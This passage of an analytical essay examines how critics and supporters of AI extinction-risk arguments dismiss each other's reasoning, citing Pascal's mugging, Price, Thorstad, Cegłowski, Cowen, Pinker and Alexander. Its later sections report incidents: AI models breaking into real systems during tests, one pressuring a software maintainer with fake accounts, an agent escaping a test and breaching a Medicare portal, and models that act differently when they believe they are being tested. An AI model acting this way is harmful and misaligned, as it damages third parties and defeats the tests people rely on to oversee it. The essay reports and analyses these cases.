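This works against someone who is free to make up the numbers. But it would be a poor way to treat every large danger, because we could then dismiss any threat by pointing out how bad it would be. Yudkowsky complained in 2009 that people were already doing something similar with large rewards. According to a summary of his post *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, they dismiss a gamble as a form of Pascal's Wager merely because the payoff is big. A big payoff doesn't mean that the chance of getting it is small, or that some opposite possibility cancels it out.

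*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* brings the problem closer to AI risk by replacing the magic with published science. The mugger shows Pascal estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years. With an average population of a billion, about ten quadrillion people could still be born if humanity survives, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in a quadrillion would be worth ten lives on average. But it is hard to see how anyone could know that an action had lowered the risk by that much rather than raised it by the same amount.

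The usual estimates of AI risk are far higher than that. The median AI researcher in the survey of 1,321 gave 5%. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% implies about 30 million expected deaths among people alive today. So the general claim that AI might cause human extinction is not a mugging. A request for money to prevent it could still be one if the chance that the money would help is tiny and nobody has evidence about that chance.

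### Price's low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) thinks that people who dismiss AI risk have forgotten a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. He hoped his title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, would become a slogan for the rule, as familiar as "correlation is not causation". Price was not a neutral observer, because he had helped to run a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

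His main example of the mistake is Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build one, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. It ended by contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of "actual risks".

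Price first replied in July 2023, in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). In the later paper, he points out that some leading AI scientists, including Stuart Russell, take the danger seriously, and that the journal had not assembled comparable expertise to show they were wrong. He accepts that major figures disagree about the danger. But because wrongly ignoring it could do so much harm, he thinks people who want to set it aside have much more to prove than people who want to investigate it.

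Price takes this unequal burden of proof from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because they badly want to avoid sending a real one home. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Both decide how much evidence to require based on how bad each kind of error would be, but this doesn't make them any better at telling the cases apart.

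He also recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued for hours that cold weather could make the seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and the company's managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could threaten our species.

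We remember the *Challenger* engineers because they were right, so we can't use their story to estimate how often such warnings are correct. But it does show that the launch wasn't worth the risk, even by the managers' own standards of care. A delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of seven lives, so the engineers didn't have to prove that the seals would fail.

With AI, the cost of caution, C, is in dispute. *Nature*'s two reasons bear on C, but not on how likely a catastrophe is. If talk of doom encourages an arms race in AI weapons, heeding a false warning could itself lead to a disaster. The bar is then not automatically low for either side, and somebody has to estimate how much the talk contributes to the race. *Nature* asserted that it does contribute, but gave no estimate. Price proposes working on present and future risks together, which would avoid some of the cost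 if the same rules can deal with both.

Price's rule also applies to investigating a danger and guarding against it, not to how confidently anyone should believe in it. A doctor may order tests for a suspected heart attack while thinking that the patient probably has indigestion. When critics raise Pascal's mugging, Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny and that we have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. His reply therefore depends on those people's probabilities being at least somewhat reliable.

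### Who has to justify the probability

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that people have justified the probabilities they use. He is a critic of longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be one of our main moral priorities. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (Thorstad, 2025) describes a move that he thinks longtermists make too often. A critic says that a claim is implausible to begin with and that nobody has given enough evidence for it. Its defenders reply, without offering more evidence, that the claim deserves at least a modest probability, such as 1%, and that this is enough when so much is at stake.

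He is thinking mainly of the "time of perils" hypothesis, according to which humanity is in unusual danger now, but the danger will fall to almost nothing and stay there if we survive the next few centuries. Longtermists need a claim like this because preventing extinction this century achieves much less if we are likely to go extinct in the next.

One of his targets is the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whose *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) had appeared two months earlier. It builds on the point that an argument that a risk is tiny may be flawed. Suppose you are 99% confident in a theory on which some project is worth 1 unit, and give 1% to a theory on which it is worth a million. The average, weighted by your confidence in each theory, is about 10,000 units, and nearly all of it comes from the theory you think is probably wrong. So you can't conclude that little is at stake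 just because your favourite theory implies it.

Thorstad answers that people can go on inventing scenarios to offset each other for as long as they like, which he calls the naming game. Against Pascal's Wager, critics invent a god who punishes believers, and someone else can then invent another who rewards them. Thorstad adds a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He thinks we should dismiss this idea as wildly implausible rather than invent an equally joyful future to balance it, and he would happily give it a probability below 1 in 10^100.

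He argues that most strong claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because they have countless rivals and can't all be true. This is right about detailed scenarios, for the same reason that at least seven of eight competing theories about Kennedy's death must be false. The argument is weaker against a broad claim such as "AI will cause a catastrophe in some way", which is true if any one of many scenarios happens.

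Thorstad also quotes a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 0.01% chance to an estimate that the future could contain 10^52 happy people. That makes the expected number 10^48, so lowering the risk of extinction by just 1 in 10^20 would be worth 10^28 lives. The blogger could be wrong by a factor of a trillion and reach the same decision. No realistic discovery about AI could change that decision either, which is a good sign that the reasoning has become a Pascal's mugging.

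Using the move repeatedly weakens the case for action. If the case depends on five doubtful claims, and each has a 1% chance given the ones before it, the chance that they are all true is 1 in 10 billion. At that probability, the expected benefit of saving all 8 billion people alive today is less than one life. Defenders can count future people too, but that may require further doubtful claims. Some philosophers would also ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. Thorstad mentions proposed thresholds from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 10^16, and points out that the probability of a long enough chain of doubtful claims can fall below even the lowest.

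Yetter-Chappell replied in a comment on Thorstad's post that his own essay already made an exception for cases where an opposite possibility cancels the first. He thought the time of carols was far less credible than the time of perils. He also said he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that 1% was an illustration for people who already found it reasonable. He had been criticising an earlier paper in which Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that this might count against the overwhelming importance of reducing extinction risk.

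Yetter-Chappell is right that "probably false" is not enough reason to ignore a danger. Most people insure their houses, even though the houses will probably never burn down. But, as Thorstad says, being unable to rule something out does not make it 1% likely. Their main disagreement is whether the probability of the time of perils is near 1% or millions of times smaller, and their exchange contains almost no evidence on that. Thorstad's request for "more and better direct arguments" is reasonable, but anyone who starts with a probability far below one in a million needs to argue for that too.

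Much of the dispute matters less if we count only people alive now. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggested that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the spending saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. This reasoning is ordinary, since people wear cycle helmets against much smaller risks. But the 1 in 100,000 figure is a judgement. If it is a hundred times too high, each life costs $1.25 million and there are many better uses for the money. It is therefore more useful to argue about whether the spending would work than to estimate again how many people might live in the distant future.

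### Responses short of full rejection

Ignoring a warning completely makes sense if B is below the threshold even for the best judge the reader could consult. That is often true for the physics lecturer faced with his fortieth perpetual-motion machine. In other cases, the reader can do something between ignoring the warning and accepting it.

**Discounting** means assigning the conclusion a low probability and acting on that probability. It suits a reader who can't tell sound arguments in the genre from unsound ones, or who would need a long time to read them, when some precautions are only a small burden. At a base rate of 1%, she should take any precaution whose net benefit if the danger is real is more than 99 times the loss if it isn't. At the same 1%, an official might be justified in requiring AI companies to report accidents, but not in closing them down. People who say they are discounting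 an argument have often stopped thinking about it, and so act as if its conclusion had a probability of zero.

**Sampling a few of the best arguments** suits a good judge facing a large genre of very uneven quality. Reading 1,000 arguments at two hours each would take about a year of full-time work, but reading ten takes less than a week. If 10% of the best arguments are sound instead of 1%, the reader in the second row of the table needs B to be only 3 times C. She should ask someone who accepts the conclusion to choose the sample, so that she doesn't just refute the weakest arguments. If the sampled arguments all depend on a premise she can show to be false, she has a good reason to doubt other arguments that use it. If they fail for unrelated reasons, she has learned much less about the ones she hasn't read.

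**Relying on a trusted reader** is best when someone else is a much better judge and the subject takes years to learn. If that person accepts only 2% of unsound arguments, while she accepts 30%, consulting them lowers her threshold from 33C to 2.2C and saves most of the reading time. But a low rate of accepting unsound arguments is not enough, since a critic who rejects everything would have a rate of zero. She should find out whether the trusted reader has ever accepted a warning of this kind, or what would have made them accept one.

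People qualified to judge a risk may also have a stake in the answer. The lawyer Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, asked how a court could decide whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. About half of the world's particle physicists use CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, and most of the others know people who do. All five members of the group that assessed the collider's safety worked in CERN's theory division.

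A judge who couldn't evaluate the physics could still have looked at how the safety argument changed. In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, other physicists showed that CERN's collider might. CERN then argued that any black holes would evaporate, and commissioned a new argument after a leading theorist questioned that one in 2004. A physicist who had worked on a safety report later called the conclusion of such reviews "foregone". Johnson thinks this history could suggest that the collider's defenders had started from the answer they wanted, though he does not infer that the collider was dangerous.

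Changing one's reasons can also be a sign of progress. Ord and colleagues praised the last of these arguments, published in 2008, because it no longer relied on a single claim. Physicists had several theories on which black holes would evaporate. If those theories were wrong, a black hole would be dangerous only if it lost its electric charge quickly, which seemed unlikely. If it did, similar black holes made by cosmic rays should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million.

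To guard against bias, Ord and colleagues recommend appointing one team to make an objective assessment and another to argue that the danger is real, and having them repeatedly criticise each other's work. A reader with little time can do a small version of this by asking one person she trusts on each side of the AI debate for their views, then asking each to answer the other's main point. If both work for companies that build AI, she should also find someone who doesn't.

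**Setting the argument aside with a stated condition for reopening it** works best when better evidence is likely to arrive soon and waiting would do little harm. If B is 50 times C, the reader in the second row would gain 0.153C on average by reading now. If evidence expected next year would cut the share of unsound arguments that fool her from 30% to 2%, she gains more by waiting, unless the delay would lose more than about 60% of the benefit. The delay could easily lose that much if the danger could arrive within the year or would take years to prepare for.

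She should choose a condition that other people could check. "When there are better arguments" is too vague, because she herself will decide whether they are better. The debaters' question about whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down is a better example. They expected the answer to reduce their disagreement only slightly, so finding such a system would be a reason to reread the arguments, not necessarily to accept them. She should also set a date to reread them, because a dangerous system might not show any of these abilities when evaluators test it.

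## AI risk arguments that were rejected as a class

People who dismiss warnings about AI often give several reasons, and only some of them concern genre. To judge a dismissal fairly, we have to separate the critic's claims about the kind of argument from his claims about its premises. We can then ask of the former claims which class he had in mind, which past cases he compared, whether he counted them, whether he could have judged the content, and how much harm a mistake would have done.

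### Cegłowski's visitors in robes

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave at a web conference in Zagreb. He asks his listeners to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door, announce that a UFO will visit Earth in two years, and completely persuade them after an hour of conversation. But the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so all the listeners' experience suggests that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski calls this way of judging them the outside view, which "doesn't care about content".

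The listener in Cegłowski's story would be right to close the door on the UFO group. Such groups have announced many arrivals, none of which happened, and she can recognise the class without knowing whether this group is right. But the story supports dismissing AI risk arguments only if they belong in the same class. Cegłowski was criticising Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and he found real similarities between the two cases, including a being with godlike powers, a feeling of urgency and a need for money. The main difference is that nobody has seen the UFO, whereas computers exist and companies are trying to make them more intelligent. Cegłowski also did not say which movements he would include in the class, or count how often they had been right.

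He also calls himself "an incredibly persuadable person". When he lived in Vermont, he used to listen to a late-night radio show about UFOs on the drive home, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that one was about to abduct him. AI scenarios give him the same feeling. His persuadability is a good reason for him to distrust that feeling, but his listeners may be better judges than he is. He hoped to "vaccinate" them with a caricature of Bostrom's argument, in which a robot built to tell jokes improves itself over a weekend until everyone who hears it dies laughing. Psychologists later tried to inoculate people against fake news in a similar way, with doubtful results.

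Cegłowski then lists what he calls outside arguments, mostly about what belief in AI risk does to people. Only some of them could affect how likely we should think the danger is.

| Cegłowski's complaint | Does it bear on whether the danger is real? |
|---|---|
| Believers multiply enormous numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities | Only for arguments that need such sums |
| The belief works like a religion, with a god and several kinds of immortality | It makes the number of believers weaker evidence |
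| Enthusiasts give more credit to more outlandish ideas | It makes the surviving arguments weaker evidence |
| Nobody can test the ideas by experiment | Yes, because mistakes are harder to find |
| Believers also expect nanotechnology or think we live in a simulation | Only if the argument depends on those beliefs |
| Technology leaders become megalomaniacs who want to save the world | No |
| Companies collect more data and increase surveillance | No |

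The religious comparison is the easiest to misuse. If the idea of a superintelligent machine satisfies a need that religion used to satisfy, people would believe in it whether or not it was true. Their belief would then be little evidence of danger, but it wouldn't be evidence of safety either. The last two complaints may be correct and important, but they describe harm that the belief does, so they belong in C, the loss from heeding a false warning. Cegłowski worried about this loss and quoted a remark that many of us will die of cholera if everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains.

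Cegłowski's own opening story supports checking an argument's content. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. This was a warning of human extinction from a new technology, made by the people building it, and Cegłowski calls it a legitimate concern. The physicists calculated the risk and found a satisfactory margin of safety. He says they could trust the result because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for AI.

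The talk also contains eleven objections to the premises, so Cegłowski was not only rejecting a genre. In one, he doubted that a mind able to discuss Shakespeare would care only about making paper clips, since complex minds probably have complex motives. Researchers still disagree about this. In another, he expected an AI to need a long childhood, perhaps decades, because it would have to learn from people at a human pace. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, so this objection now looks weak, at least for mathematics.

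Another of his objections weakens his own case. He argued that people who can't build a secure webcam will never write flawless ethics into a machine that keeps redesigning itself. If he is right, we should be less hopeful about controlling such a machine, and building one would be more dangerous.

### Cowen's distrust of long arguments

In the blog post *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, March 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that people worried about AI start with a couple of assumptions and "lay out a chain of abstract reasoning", adding one dubious assumption after another. Cowen called this harsh but not far from his own view.

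An argument gets weaker with every step it depends on, but a critic has to say how doubtful the steps are. If an argument has six steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, there is a 26% chance that all six are true. If each is only 30% likely, the chance is 0.07%. Cegłowski counted six premises in Bostrom's argument, but the first two are that thinking minds exist and that the brain is an ordinary physical object. If the first four premises are each 95% likely and the last two, about how fast an AI would think and whether it would keep improving itself, are each 50% likely, the whole argument has a 20% chance of being true. Most of the doubt then comes from the last two premises, so it would be better to argue about those than about the number of steps.

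Arguments that AI will be safe can also depend on many steps. Someone might expect people to notice a dangerous fault in time, agree on what to do, and still be able to do it, but each of these steps could fail.

In an essay that The Free Press reprinted, Cowen wrote that nearly all living Americans have known only American dominance, relative safety at home and no truly radical change in technology. He argued that they have been living in a bubble "outside of history", which AI will burst. Nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, so he thought any specific scenario for AI was unlikely. He concluded that arguing with predictions of doom on their own terms was the wrong response, though he supported work on making AI safe.

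This argument rejects a whole class of arguments, detailed forecasts of what a major new technology will do. The class is a sensible one, and its forecasts probably do have a poor record. But that record includes hopeful forecasts as well as gloomy ones, so we can't use it to predict which way AI will go. It also concerns broad, long-run effects, and a specific danger can be foreseeable even when those are not. An engineer can see that a particular reactor might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will have changed society in 200 years.

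Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is reasoning that because nobody has any idea how something will go, it will be fine. He said people had reasoned this way for years about when powerful AI would arrive, and that since 2017 AI had moved faster than most of them expected. In his example, if astronomers saw an alien starship approaching Earth, we would have no idea what would happen, but we wouldn't conclude that we were safe.

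Cowen called this a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said Alexander had ignored his points that AI was coming anyway, that China would matter a great deal, and that people may not be able to make AI safer until they see more progress. He also complained that Alexander had not engaged with historical reasoning.

He had a point, because these reasons for going ahead don't depend on the fallacy. But they concern what to do rather than how likely a catastrophe is. If China would build dangerous AI whatever Americans did, an American pause would achieve less, which lowers B, the benefit of heeding a sound warning. The chance of a catastrophe would be no lower, and a race with China could raise it. Alexander's objection therefore still applies to anyone who concludes from "nobody can predict this" that the risk is low.

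Cowen also mentioned a negative bias in long "rationalist" treatments of AI. (The rationalists are an online community, including Alexander and Yudkowsky, that tries to improve human reasoning.) If such essays come out gloomy whether or not AI is dangerous, then another gloomy essay is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Someone could test this claim, for example by checking how the same writers' long essays on other dangers turned out.

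If the past 80 years have been unusually calm, as Cowen's essay claims, people who cite false alarms from those years may also be relying on a poor guide to a time of rapid change.

### The dispute after Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and posted that the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity this decade. Evan Hubinger then supported him with an estimate of more than 10%.

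Better-known people had resigned with similar warnings and attracted less attention than Coxon. Fortune (2026) suggests that timing explains the difference. There was no public backlash against AI when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. Polls show most Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so Coxon had a receptive audience. The size of the reaction is therefore little evidence about whether Coxon was right.

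Coxon's post was mainly testimony, since it told readers what he and his colleagues believed but gave few of their reasons. Readers can reasonably judge testimony by its source, so a reader who distrusts Coxon may give his post little weight without rejecting any argument for AI risk. She would be rejecting arguments by genre only if she treated other people's longer arguments the same way.

The clearest rejection by genre was an editorial, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). The editors wrote that they would be concerned if they hadn't heard "countless predictions" from experts about threats to human existence. They gave examples, which need checking one at a time:

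- In 1970 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next decade. This was a flat prediction, and it was badly wrong. Ehrlich's speciality was butterflies, so he was not warning about his own field.
- In 1977 President Carter said the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. In his speech, this was what would happen if oil consumption kept growing by 5% a year, and it didn't.
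- The editors quote Greta Thunberg as saying in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. The claim may well be false, but it sets a deadline for acting and gives no date for extinction. Human survival past 2023 does not refute it.

The editorial also mentions nuclear winter, which nobody has tested because there has been no nuclear war. At the top, it quotes Coxon as saying that AI "can kill us all by the end of the decade". This turns his report of what AI developers think could happen into a plain statement of his own, though the editorial gives his actual words further down.

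Ehrlich's warning is the only one of the editors' examples that clearly failed in the way their argument needs, and they seem to have chosen all of them because the disasters didn't happen. None of the warnings came from people who were building the thing they feared. A fair count of past warnings might still justify a low starting probability for Coxon's claim. But the editors went from a few false alarms to being unconcerned, which also requires showing that the remaining risk is too small to matter, and that is much harder when everyone's life is at stake.

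Other critics wanted evidence. Fortune (2026) quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting" because he had described no specific negligence that anyone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon wasn't really blowing the whistle, since he had revealed no private information about either company's practices. Neither critic was rejecting the argument by its genre, because both could have made the same complaint about someone who resigned from a chemical factory, and Coxon could have answered it by producing documents.

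In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but thinks that interviewers let them off too easily. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to a recent case in which an OpenAI model had hacked another company. Ball thinks CNN should then have asked whether that was all he had. He also complains that nobody asked Hubinger where his 10% came from. These are good questions, and a reader can ask them without assuming that the answers will be bad.

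Ball also argues that people who work in AI have mostly been wrong in their predictions, which could be a useful base rate if he counted them. He worries too that talk of extinction hides fraud, deepfakes and other present harms, much as *Nature*'s editors had argued in 2023. In his later article for *Prospect*, he wrote that the real counter-argument is about "the framing" and not about probabilities, because the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. That may be a good reason to invite other experts onto television, but a regulator deciding how much precaution to require still needs some idea of the probability.

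Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, distrusted the people warning about AI risk. In an article there, *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, he noted that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists were everywhere among both the people developing AI and those warning about it. A friend told him that the strangeness of these people didn't mean the risks weren't real, and he agreed. Two days later, in a second article there, *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, he described reading a report on AI risk by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US government. He found that its footnotes led overwhelmingly to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others he already distrusted.

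This was a useful check, because if the RAND report's view of the danger rests only on those writers' word, the report adds little to what they had already said. But an author may also cite Bostrom for an argument that she has examined herself, and then Bostrom's character hardly matters. To tell which is the case, Marshall would have to look at what each footnote supports.

He drew a more careful conclusion than most of the other critics. He wrote that he didn't know who the reliable narrators were, and that this left his own analysis "very incomplete". He did not infer from the faults of the people who called AI dangerous that it was safe, and he still supported checking that new AI systems are safe before companies build or release them, and giving public institutions a say in the decision. Someone who can't judge an argument, and trusts nobody else to judge it, can reasonably favour precautions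 that would be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely.

### Pinker and Alexander

The longest exchange of the autumn began when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks formal debates reward clever put-downs and don't help anyone find the truth. He stood by his claim that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns our bodies into paper clips. Alexander had accused him of spreading personal attacks, such as the suggestion that people fear AI because they are male or lead unconventional lives. Pinker denied the accusation and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

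Pinker supported his verdict of "preposterous" with arguments, which *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes and answers. The first is that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep increasing until a machine knows everything. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

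Alexander replies that his case does not need such a strong claim. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He adds that mental abilities tend to rise together in humans, rats, primates and birds, and that the AI models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. This is good evidence that a general improvement in ability is possible, but it does not show how much power such an improvement would give a machine, which is what matters for extinction.

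Alexander also cites Pinker's record. In 2022 the best models failed at simple problems, such as counting trophies on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would solve them, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker said he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. These forecasts turned out badly, and a reader should trust his next forecast of AI progress less. But Alexander is judging an opponent by his record, as critics do when they list failed prophecies, and this is fair only for the kind of claim that Pinker got wrong. The mathematics that AI has since produced needed no laboratory experiments, so it doesn't test Pinker's point that a machine would have to learn about the physical world slowly.

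Pinker answered in November with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases biological weapons and then uses drones to kill the survivors. He remarks that 2027, the year *AI 2027* called most likely, was about six weeks away. That year was a guess at when AI would reach the abilities the story depends on, and the killing happens in 2030. A quiet 2027 would therefore count against the scenario's timing, but would not mean that a prediction of extinction had failed. As with the theories about Kennedy's death, the details make this story much less likely than the broader possibility that AI wipes us out, which Alexander puts at between one in five and one in three.

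Some of the later dispute appears in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in which the novelist awards points to each man. By this account, both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated. Pinker calls numerical estimates of doom "moods with decimal points", and thinks we are protected because AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply. Alexander expects people to hand control of that supply to AI. They disagree about a premise, and evidence could bear on it, such as how much of a power grid or chip factory companies already let AI run without human approval.

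It is reasonable to object to decimal points in a probability estimate that has no stated basis, but the objection applies equally to a sceptic's 0.1%. A person who refuses to give any number still has to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, and her decision will imply a rough range of probabilities.

### Testing the label "marketing"

Many people dismissed the warnings of 2026 as a way to sell AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social media accounts that called the warnings a paid influence campaign, sometimes on behalf of the left and sometimes to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. These dismissals combine a claim about motive with a claim that the warnings are exaggerated, and we can test the two claims separately.

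On motive, Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that people outside the companies are just as worried as people inside. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. The median in the other survey of AI researchers was 5%, which is lower but still worrying. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon won't profit if his warnings raise Anthropic's value, because he left before his shares vested.

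Warnings about AI risk come about equally from people with and without a financial stake in AI. If the warnings were a sales technique, they would come mostly from people with something to sell, so having a stake can't be the main reason for them. A financial interest can also give people a reason to play down the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

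Alexander goes too far when he calls all the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". A company can make commercial use of a fear its founders sincerely held long before, which is close to what Ball suggests. Sincere beliefs can also be wrong, and the academics in the survey may have been persuaded by the same arguments as everyone else.

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would give access only to selected organisations. Some commentators dismissed this as marketing exaggeration. Others objected that Anthropic had published too little for outsiders to judge the claim, for example about how many of the reported flaws were false alarms. This second objection was a request for evidence, and would have applied equally to a company announcing good news.

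Some evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and, unlike Anthropic, has none to sell. That April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to break through the institute's small, weakly defended test network. A reader who had ignored Anthropic's announcement because of its source had good reason to change her mind after the test.

The institute's result did not answer all of the critics' questions. The test network was weakly defended, which made it easier to attack than a bank's, and the test could not show how many of the flaws Anthropic reported were real. But stronger results followed. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The institute had turned off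 the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

So calling Anthropic's claim "marketing" was a poor way to judge whether AI could hack. The company may have enjoyed the publicity, but it was substantially right about the model's ability. We can't tell from this whether AI could cause human extinction, which requires much more than breaking into computers.

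### Testing the label "science fiction"

Calling an argument science fiction can mean that it resembles a story or that it describes something impossible. The resemblance is easy to see, but it is weak evidence that the argument is wrong. H. G. Wells wrote about time machines, but in 1914 he also wrote about atomic bombs, which were built three decades later. The second meaning assumes that what the argument describes is impossible, which is what the critic needs to show.

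Sometimes a genre label describes only how someone tells a story. In *Some of All Fears* (2026), the commentator Andrew Sharp mentions a "viral, sci-fi rendition" of an incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test. Sharp could be right that the account was sensationalized, but the escape did happen.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

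The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July, which it examined in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the situation and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, however, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how they would behave if they didn't think they were.

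These cases count against Cegłowski's objection that an AI on a server would have to achieve its goals by talking to people, who would be as hard to persuade as a cat that doesn't want to go into its carrier. The models in these incidents acted directly on other computers. The cases also show that a capable system can do serious damage while pursuing an ordinary task, without hatred or a desire for power. Critics had often treated this possibility as a plot device.

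But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Its operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Mitchell considers this a security failure. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) takes a similar view of another breach, in which an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal. He thinks the real danger is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a future "machine god" is making it worse.

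Korman and Mitchell's explanation of what happened is plausible but less reassuring than it may sound, because people who worry about losing control of AI also expect companies to make careless mistakes and operators to stop paying attention. The two explanations differ on what would happen with a much more capable model, and incidents with today's models provide little evidence about that.

How much a critic should change his mind depends on what he expected beforehand. Suppose that such incidents were 90% likely if AI is on course to escape human control. Someone like Korman, who expects bad security anyway, might have thought them 60% likely even if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a 1% estimate of the danger to about 1.5%. A critic who thought that models broke out of tests only in films might have put the chance at 5% if AI is not on that course. His likelihood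 ratio is 18, which would raise the same 1% estimate to about 15%. The figures are invented, but the critic who relied on the label has much more to reconsider than the one who had thought about computer security.

Even he has no reason to jump to near certainty. To get from these incidents to human extinction, a model would have to keep operating after people tried to stop it, gain control of things people need to survive, and use that control against them or without regard for them. The question that forecasters found most informative in their eight-week debate also required a model to avoid being shut down. OpenAI's model did not do this, if Mitchell is right that its operators could have switched it off at any time.

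## Criticisms of AI risk arguments that were rejected as a class

People who worry about AI have their own ways of dismissing critics without reading them. They call a critic a denialist, point out who pays him, bring up that he once predicted AI would stall, or say that he hasn't read the arguments. Any of these can be a fair reason to give his criticism less weight, or an excuse for not answering it.

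### Calling critics denialists

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) contains the fullest comparison between doubting AI risk and denying established science. Yampolskiy defined AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk", adapting the wording of Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. He argued that climate denial had dangerously delayed government action and that denial of AI risk could also do lasting harm.

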